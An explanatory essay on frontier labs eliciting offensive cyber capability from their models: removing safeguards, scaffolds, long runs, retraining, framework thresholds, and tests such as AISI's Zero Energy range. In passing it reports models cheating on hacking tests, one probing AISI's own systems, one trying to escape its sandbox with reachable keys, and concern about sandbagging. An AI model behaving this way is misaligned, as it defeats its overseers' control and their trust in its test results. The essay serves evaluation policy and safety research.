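# Should frontier AI labs elicit offensive hacking ability from their own models?

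## What it means to elicit hacking ability from a model

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it can do dangerous things, including breaking into computers. The testers give the model a target system, usually a mock-up, and record how far into it the model gets. Some governments run the same kind of test; Britain does so through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The tests measure the model's offensive cyber capability, meaning its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

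A model seldom shows its full hacking ability when simply asked. Its developer may have trained it to refuse, and even one that complies can do more with a command line and a day to work than in reply to a single question. Capability elicitation is the deliberate effort to get a model to show the most it can do, by removing obstacles, adding tools and letting it try again. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that without such techniques, testers may significantly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could later get out of the same model. This error is called under-elicitation. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that compares elicitation techniques, reports that in numerous cases people have discovered a model's hidden abilities only later, sometimes long after its release.

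In 2026 several tests reached real companies' systems, and testing that had been a technical routine became the subject of a policy dispute. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts one case, in which a test accidentally reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### A small invented test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a web shop. She sets up a fake online bookshop, with a search box and a customer database, on a computer with no internet connection. She hides a line of nonsense text in the database, where visitors shouldn't be able to see it, gives the model a command line, and tells it to retrieve the text. The model types an apostrophe into the search box and gets a database error. It infers that the shop inserts visitors' words directly into its database commands, so it writes a search query that makes the database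 print the hidden line.

The careless handling of the search box is a vulnerability, and the query that takes advantage of it is an exploit. The hidden line is the flag, and the whole exercise is a capture-the-flag task. Testers like these tasks because they can score them just by checking whether the model returned the right text. The isolated computer is a sandbox, meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anyone else's system. The tester would have built a cyber range if she had put the bookshop on a simulated company network, with staff laptops and a file server, and asked the model to work its way from one machine to the next until it controlled them all. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, and AISI has acknowledged that the ranges lacked things a well-defended company would have, such as defenders who respond to an attack and penalties for setting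 off alarms.

The tester planted the bookshop's flaw herself, so it affects nobody outside the test. But if the model ignores the search box and breaks in through an unknown flaw in the database software, that flaw also affects the thousands of real shops that use the software. A flaw unknown to the people who could fix it is called a zero-day, and Anthropic's testers now look for zero-days on purpose. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may solve an old exercise because it remembers the published answer, but it cannot remember a flaw that no one had found. In these tests, Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an attacker crash machines remotely.

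Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, which had found the flaws, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks concerned Anthropic more than the ability to find bugs, and was a main reason Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release.

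Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a released model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and monitoring accounts. If the tester had used the public version of the model on her bookshop, it might have refused, and she would have learned little about whether it was capable of the job.

### Four practices under one word

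Elicitation covers four different activities. A tester can observe the model as customers get it, test it with its safeguards removed, give it tools and a long time to work, or train it further to hack better. A single test often combines several of these.

Observing the released model shows what a customer can do with it today, which depends on the safeguards as much as on the model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, although in testing the same model had found unknown flaws and chained them to escape a browser's sandbox. Anthropic describes a similar gap. Classifiers on its Fable 5 model detect hacking work and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Its sibling model, Mythos 5, scores far higher on tasks such as exploit development.

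Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to see the abilities they hide. The lab can switch off the classifiers or supply a version of the model that no longer refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made such a version of gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. A short extra round of training that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests reduced refusals to nearly zero and preserved the model's general ability. Testers can also remove safeguards one layer at a time, as SecureBio did for biology in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the classifiers off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, a weakness that the full set of safeguards had hidden. OpenAI then supplied a variant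 that did refuse. Results from a model without its safeguards don't show how the released product would behave, and AISI gives that warning about its own results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

To get far into a network, a willing model also needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. The common techniques AISI lists are prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having groups of copies criticise each other. Citing research on such techniques, AISI says their effect is comparable to multiplying the computing power used in training by five to twenty. The scaffold can be simple. For the OpenBSD search, Carlini and colleagues put the software and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find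 a security vulnerability in this program." Copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy checked the reports. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000. When OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the model had this ability "with the right tools and access", so the claim is about the model when it is equipped with them.

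Further training goes beyond all this because it changes the model to make it a better attacker. To simulate an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of seven figures in dollars, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, giving it a command line and a web browser. Its scores on professional-level tasks rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five small simulated networks it made no progress without hints, and it still performed worse than o3, another OpenAI model of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early. OpenAI published the study but did not release the altered weights.

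A person can consistently accept observing a released model but reject training it further, because the methods differ in the risks they create. Observing the public version adds no new danger, since any customer could have typed the same requests. Removing safeguards creates an unguarded copy inside the lab, though the ability was already in the weights. Building a scaffold creates new software that would be useful to an attacker who obtained it, and long runs with real tools give the model more chances to access something it shouldn't. Further training, if it works, produces a model that hacks better than the one the lab set out to measure, so the lab has created a new danger, and a thief could copy the model.

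The reply is that attackers will not hold back. Wallace and colleagues point out that earlier developers of downloadable models reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, even though a determined attacker would retrain it first. The argument is strong for these models, because a lab that skips the retraining is not testing what an attacker will use. It is weaker for a model that stays on the lab's servers, because an outsider would ordinarily have to steal the weights before retraining them. The case for eliciting hacking ability from such a model rests on the risk of theft or on forecasting, since AISI thinks that a heavily elicited model may give an early look at what later models will do without that elicitation.

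It is also uncertain how much danger the training adds. OpenAI's small gain comes from one 2025 model and a modest set of exercises that included no real zero-days. By contrast, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that a mixture of additional training and human expertise took the company's AI agents past every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*).

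### The same skill on both sides

The bookseller's own programmer, checking the site before it opens, would type the same apostrophe into the same search box. Security work is dual use in that attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. Defenders often also need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

With language models, the overlap extends further, into ordinary programming. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack; the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Outside measurements are consistent with that account. In May 2026, AISI found that the length of hacking task a model can finish alone was doubling about as fast as the 4.2 months that METR, a research non-profit, had found for software tasks in general. The similar rates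 don't prove a common cause, but they make it doubtful that a lab could keep improving its models at programming without also improving them at hacking. A lab that refuses to train a model for attack may therefore still produce one that is good at it.

Defenders have already benefited from AI's cybersecurity abilities. CSIS gives two examples. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After a break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the British government is trying out frontier models to defend its own networks.

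Attackers and defenders can benefit from a dual-use ability to different degrees and at different times. Even a patch can help attackers by showing them where the bug was, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which looks at flaws that are already public but that many owners have yet to patch. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, as they did with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short run if labs release such models carelessly. Because Anthropic sells these models, its optimism about the long run deserves somewhat less weight than its concession about the short run.

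### From puzzles to company networks

AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks. At the start of 2025 these short exercises were still hard enough to be informative. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model had completed one of its expert-level tasks before April 2025. By the end of the year, the exercises were much less informative. The best scores on Cybench, a public collection, rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. On the hardest private tasks of Irregular, a company that tests models for the labs, scores rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 percent by late autumn. But Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* found models unreliable in open-ended networks, where they lost track of what they had tried. Testers moved to such networks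 next. In spring 2026 AISI was using The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in April. By December AISI had built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and two OpenAI models had broken into that as well, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

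### The questions at issue

Dual use complicates the question of whether a lab should elicit hacking ability at all, because its model may have that ability even if the lab never looks for it. A lab that does look has to decide how far to go. Someone may accept switching off safeguards and giving the model good tools, but still object to training it for attack.

A model is harder to contain in a more realistic test, because it has more resources to use. Slater described to Axios a model that tried to escape its test environment into the underlying cloud machine, using whatever keys it could reach. The lab must separately decide what to reveal afterwards. A test can produce a score, a method and a list of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, and each of these is useful to different readers, some of them hostile.

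The last element is authorisation, which means permission from someone with the power to refuse or stop a test. In July 2026 US agencies were working towards an August deadline for a classified process to measure what frontier models can do, while leading labs complained that government testing was largely ad hoc. The power to measure a model is different from the power to permit a test, and it was not obvious that anyone outside the labs had the power to permit one.

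## How testers draw out a model's full ability

A lab that tests a model's hacking ability has to decide how much effort to put into drawing it out. Its testers can remove the model's refusals, write better prompts, supply tools, allow more attempts and longer runs, and retrain the model. The later steps in this list generally take more work.

### Removing refusals and classifiers

Many scoring programs don't distinguish a refusal from an inability to answer. Switching off the safeguards removes this error from the score but doesn't make the model more skilled. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with downloadable weights, has an example from biology. On three of its four biology knowledge tests, the scoring program marked every response that didn't match the reference answer as wrong, including refusals.

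A lab can draw out its model's full ability with few resources, by turning off the classifiers and giving the model the kind of short retraining that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Outside testers usually need the lab's help to do this. The risk is that a copy without safeguards will answer anyone who gains access to it.

### Better prompts

A prompt can lower a score for trivial reasons. Reflection's biology tests asked for answers in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS". Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program counted their answers as missing until Reflection corrected for this.

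Testers can also include hints in the prompt. OpenAI's models all scored zero on its simulated networks in 2025, so the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds results from runs in which the model received hints. Success with hints is evidence of what the model could do for an attacker who already has a plan and wants a model to carry it out. It also gives some idea of how close the model is to succeeding alone, which can't be judged from scores of zero.

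Prompting requires little more than the testers' time. It also adds little risk, though an effective prompt is short and easy to copy.

### Tools and scaffolds

In the same exercises, OpenAI gave the model a program for running commands and a Linux computer with standard offensive tools installed. AISI's scaffold compresses the earlier part of a long run so that the model can continue when its context window would otherwise be full.

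The scaffold can matter as much as the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of publicly ranked scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks, in which pass rates ranged from 20 to 80 percent with the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI ability, cites a METR finding that, on certain tasks, how testers elicited a model mattered much more than which version they used.

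Good scaffolds take engineering time and make results harder to compare. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that if two teams each test a different model with their own best scaffold, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. A scaffold can also work with more than one model, so a stolen scaffold could strengthen whatever model the thief already had.

### More attempts and longer runs

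Suppose a model has a probability *p* of breaking into a target on any one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that one failure makes the next no more likely. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting in, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. A tester who ran the model once would probably report a failure even though an attacker who tried 20 times would probably get in.

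Real attempts are not independent, partly because copies of a model share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose the 5 percent is an average, and the model breaks into half of the targets 10 percent of the time and the other half never. Twenty attempts at each target would then succeed on 88 percent of the first half and none of the second, or 44 percent overall, instead of the 64 percent expected if attempts were independent.

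The target may also change between attempts. A login page can lock an account after several failures, and a website can block the address that the attempts come from. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls such targets stateful and assumes that an attacker gets only one try at them. An attacker with a copy of the software on their own machine can reset it and retry as often as they like. A failed attempt can also help the attacker, since a model that reads the record of it can try something else.

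The value of *p* depends on how long each attempt may last. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million, or five to six points per doubling. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on whole simulated networks, with no sign of levelling off.

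Long runs are cheap for an attacker. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the twenty attempts above would cost around $200. The tester pays far more, because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several repeats of each. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable guess at where a cost-conscious attacker would stop.

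The token limit also affects forecasts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. A tester who kept the lower limit to save money would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

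With a fixed budget, the tester must choose between one long run and many short ones. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Twenty attempts of 1.5 million tokens each would use about as many tokens as one run of that length, but on this evidence *p* would be zero for each attempt, so all twenty would fail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same choice on tasks other than hacking. Splitting a budget over ten attempts raised scores by 28 points on medical questions, but by only 6 points on command-line tasks and 3 on software engineering. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and on the command-line tasks Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Network attacks resemble the command-line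 tasks more than the medical questions, so a tester who runs many short attempts and applies the formula may still underestimate the model's ability by a wide margin.

Besides giving the model more time to reach something outside its sandbox, long runs leave a complete record of every attack that worked.

### Further training

Retraining a model to hack better takes the most effort. The tester needs exercises to train on, computing power, and repeated checks that the new version is better. The gain is uncertain. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way, its scores barely rose.

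Wei and colleagues got a clearer gain with much less. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a downloadable programming model, once through 54 practice tasks, then trained it on the records of its 33 successes. The retrained model did better on 36 tasks it hadn't seen. Doubling the amount of training raised its success rate on a single attempt at the practice tasks, but its answers became more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

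Training on past successes was one of the attacker's five options in the study. The attacker could also make more attempts, allow more steps in each one, have the model rewrite its instructions after a failure, or have it redesign its own scaffold. Wei and colleagues gave this attacker eight hours on one H100, a chip used in AI data centres, which cost less than $36. They allowed no help from human experts or stronger models because they wanted to know what the model itself made possible.

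The unimproved system solved 58 percent of the test tasks on a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised that by more than 40 percent, to at least 81 percent, though part of the gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. Having the model rewrite its instructions worked best, even though it needed only one extra call to the model after each failure. The gains were greatest where the attacker could reset the target and try again.

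The tasks came from a competition for high-school students, and the model was weak by 2026 standards, so the method is more useful than the 40 percent figure, which doesn't apply to a frontier model. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. Of the five options, only the training requires the model's weights, so an ordinary customer of a lab could use the other four if the safeguards didn't block the requests.

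### How much of the score belongs to the model

An attacker only cares whether the whole system works. A lab deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much the model contributes, since attackers may already have the rest of the system. Riegler and colleagues claim that current tests overstate harm and credit the model with what the surrounding system does.

To test the claim about credit, the researchers planted nine weaknesses in a program of about 550 lines that they had written. They then built a system that combined a model of 1.2 billion parameters, tiny next to a frontier model, with conventional security software. That software matched patterns in the source code, fed the program hand-made inputs and detected memory errors as the program ran. The full system found all nine weaknesses. The researchers then removed the hand-made parts and ran the model again. This time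 it produced no input that triggered a planted weakness. Judged by the lines of code it cited as suspicious, it located two of the nine and correctly identified the type of one of them.

Riegler and colleagues had adjusted the system over five versions against these same nine weaknesses, and they accept that the perfect score is little evidence of how it would perform on other software. They base their argument on the gap between the two results. The gap is real, but they measured it only on a very weak model. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD suggests that scaffolding matters less for frontier models, since Mythos Preview needed only a simple scaffold and a one-line request. A lab could measure what its own new model adds by running an older or publicly available model in the same scaffold and comparing the scores.

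The claim about harm rests on another experiment. A group of small models sent attack prompts to both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 225 each, asking for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help breaking into a computer. A language model acting as judge scored Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40 percent of the attacks. One of the researchers read the responses that the judge had counted as successes and found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often mistaken a neatly structured refusal for compliance. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 61 percent and the researcher's was 46 percent, so the judge's scores made two very different models look fairly similar.

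Only one person checked the responses, once each, and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published rubric also found GPT-4o much more harmful, though they put Sonnet 4 at 2 to 12 percent. The result is a good reason to distrust automated judges in refusal tests. It has less bearing on capture-the-flag tasks, where the scoring program looks for the hidden text, so a refusal can't count as a success.

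### What distorts a score

Weak effort by testers, such as setting short limits or using poor scaffolds, usually makes a score too low. The layout of a test can also lower the score. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, but AISI warns that this may be weak evidence about its ability to attack such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. A test can also be too easy to show a model's limit. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's collection of short exercises.

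Mistakes in the set-up can inflate a score. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, but an error had given it a head start, as Thesis9 notes in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The perfect score therefore overstates how easily the model would break into a similar network without that help.

A model might deliberately do badly if it suspects it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list this among the ways advanced models could undermine risk management. Sandbagging is a hard problem for testers because better prompts and longer runs work only if the model is trying. Suspicion could also raise a score, because a model that recognises an exercise can infer that somebody has planted a way in and keep looking for it long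 after a real attacker would have moved on. Networks with no planted route, such as Zero Energy, remove that clue.

Cheating is better documented. Every frontier model in a July 2026 AISI study tried to cheat on hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI regards its counts as minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, searched records of its past tests and found models that had crashed a server by flooding it when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. Counting such a crash as a success overstates the skill the test was meant to measure.

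The same behaviour can still be evidence of ability. In AISI's study, a configuration mistake made one model's task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks this might have worked against weaker security. A scoring program would record only that the model failed the task, so testers have to read the transcripts.

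Test answers also sometimes leak to the model. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, CAISI found three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a task by looking up a published solution, and one instance of o3 doing so. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. Testers can also leak the answers themselves. An early version of the system built by Riegler and colleagues reported a perfect score after reading the names of the weaknesses in comments in the program's source code.

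These errors can make a score too high or too low, so testers can't correct it just by adding a margin. Underestimates are the more persistent problem, because an attacker can always try something the testers didn't. Riegler and colleagues therefore argue that a lab should present its result as a lower bound and describe how it elicited the model's ability.

### Where measuring ends and building begins

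Wei and colleagues distinguish between computing power that an attacker spends on the current target and computing power spent beforehand on improving the system. Testers can use the same distinction as a rough boundary. A long run or a hundred attempts leaves the model unchanged, but retraining it or redesigning its scaffold gives the lab a better attacker, which may also work on targets that the testers never considered.

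Long test runs produce records of successful attacks, and Wei and colleagues improved their model with only 33 such records. Even a lab that only measures its model's hacking ability will therefore collect material for training a stronger attacker, so it has reason to guard its transcripts almost as closely as its weights.

Work on scaffolds can cross from measuring a model's ability into building a hacking tool without anyone intending it. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a program that keeps the model fixed and automatically searches for better scaffolds. Its developers ran it for seven days on 192 AI chips against a widely used web browser, using a downloadable model. It found ten zero-days, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. One could describe this as measuring what the model can do in a good scaffold, or as building a powerful tool for finding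 flaws. The software is the same under either description, so the purpose of the work can't separate measuring from building.

A lab could instead limit its testing to what a plausible attacker could do with a stated budget. McFadyen and colleagues used simple techniques that work on any task, did not tune a scaffold to each test, and presented their results as a lower bound. But attackers keep improving, so a test that matches today's attackers could soon be out of date. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolds may call for new precautions even when the model hasn't changed. However, a lab that tries to stay ahead of attackers may build the first working version of the tool it is worried about, because it has more money and expertise than most of them.

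Long runs with a good general-purpose scaffold seem the right place to stop unless attackers are likely to get the model's weights. Forecasting may reduce the need to go further. AISI is developing ways to predict a model's performance at very large budgets from cheaper runs. This is less likely to work for scaffolds and retraining, where a new design can change the result abruptly and there may be no smooth curve to extend.

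## How test results change decisions about a model

The main argument for eliciting hacking ability is that the result changes what a lab does with its model. Testers measure the model's hacking ability, and the lab compares it with a threshold, a level it has described in advance as dangerous. If the model has reached the threshold, the lab adds safeguards and decides who may use the model, and for what, based on how well the safeguards work. A risky test is hard to justify if its result can't affect any of these decisions.

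### Thresholds in the labs' frameworks

Labs publish their thresholds in documents usually called frontier AI frameworks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the thresholds of six companies as of January 2026. Most cover two abilities: giving people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an entire attack without a human. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker.

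OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of hacking ability. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find zero-days in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI therefore has a reason to test its models before it finishes training them.

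Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as new chains of zero-day exploits. Its release terms have followed its test results. It held back Mythos Preview and put classifiers on Fable 5. A model met Google DeepMind's threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm at a severe scale. A hacking score alone can't establish this, because the harm also depends on how many attackers would use the model and what they could do without it.

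All of this wording leaves room for judgement. The Forum accepts that developers must decide what counts as "significant" help, and that nobody has settled which combination of evidence proves that a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and points out that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything. It also says the framework is unclear about how much assurance the safeguards must provide. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Test results therefore influence the decision but don't determine it, and the people who decide have a commercial interest in releasing the model.

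The Forum describes developers testing a model before they add any safeguards, after they add them, and shortly before release. The first test shows how much ability the safeguards must restrict.

### GPT-6 Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a test result changing decisions about a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after preliminary tests, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability. Before it had established that the model was Critical, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

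In later tests, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model builds exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some answers in training, so it built its own version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in doing so. Human experts then directed Astra at a well-defended browser and operating system, and it built complete attacks on both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, declared the model Critical.

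A model with that label can still fail at many hacking tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware as targets, Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the most difficult level.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with more safeguards than it had given Sol. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

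One change that summer came directly from the test results. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had previously required this only for training and tests. Such monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored model. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, but that was a response to a July incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test.

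OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wants the new version to cover more of the training process. But a lab that writes its own thresholds could loosen them after an inconvenient result, so outsiders need to be able to compare the old and new versions.

### Safety cases and under-elicitation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest safety case for releasing a model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. For hacking, the argument has three premises:

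1. An attacker could not cause severe harm with the model unless it could do certain things, such as take over a company network by itself.
2. Skilled testers tried to make the model do those things and failed.
3. Attackers will not get much more out of the model than the testers did.

If all three premises are true, the lab can reasonably release the model without special safeguards against hacking. Under-elicitation makes the third premise false and leaves the second true. The test report shows real failures either way, so a reader can't detect the problem from the scores. For example, a tester who always stopped at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack.

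Once a model has crossed a threshold, the lab has to argue that its safeguards will work, rather than that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Under-elicitation weakens this argument less, because some protection remains even if the lab has misjudged how much it needs. A lab that wrongly relies on the model's inability has no such protection.

The harm from such a mistake depends partly on whether the lab can undo it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that hacking misuse is a fairly low-stakes problem for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company will probably discover small abuses before large ones and can then withdraw the model. A case described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives this some support. Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group that had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, with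 only a small number of successful intrusions. But that was in September 2025, with a much weaker model, and withdrawing a model doesn't help if someone has already stolen or downloaded the weights.

### What Zero Energy measured

AISI's Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network follows many recommended defensive practices and has no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

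GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

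The result has several limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so it measured what someone who had stolen the weights or defeated the safeguards could do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the network was smaller than a typical company's, with no internet connection and no security team on duty. The missing team may matter most, because a median run of 15 hours would give defenders time to notice an intruder experimenting on their machines.

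The error that gave the models a head start let them reach internal resources AISI had meant to block, although neither model obtained login credentials that way. The head start doesn't explain the new tools and experiments.

The result mostly confirmed OpenAI's existing rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical since September. AISI tested a pre-release version of its successor from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released that model with the same rating on 17 November, and AISI published the result on 1 December. The visible effect was on defenders. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice, which is that organisations should expose less of their systems to the internet and install patches within hours. That advice would have been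 sound before the test, but the test gave companies with reasonable defences a reason to treat it as urgent.

### What the Kimi K3 assessment could not change

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which anyone could run the model or remove its safeguards. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it together, and CAISI (2026) published their preliminary assessment on 23 July.

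On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, making the target run code of the attacker's choosing, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading US models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

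CAISI warned that there were few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and that Kimi K3's overall rating came from a single benchmark. For the comparison with US models, the testers switched off those models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker who rents a US model gets a restricted version, but one who uses Kimi K3 gets roughly what the testers saw, so the practical difference between the models for attackers is smaller than the gap in their scores.

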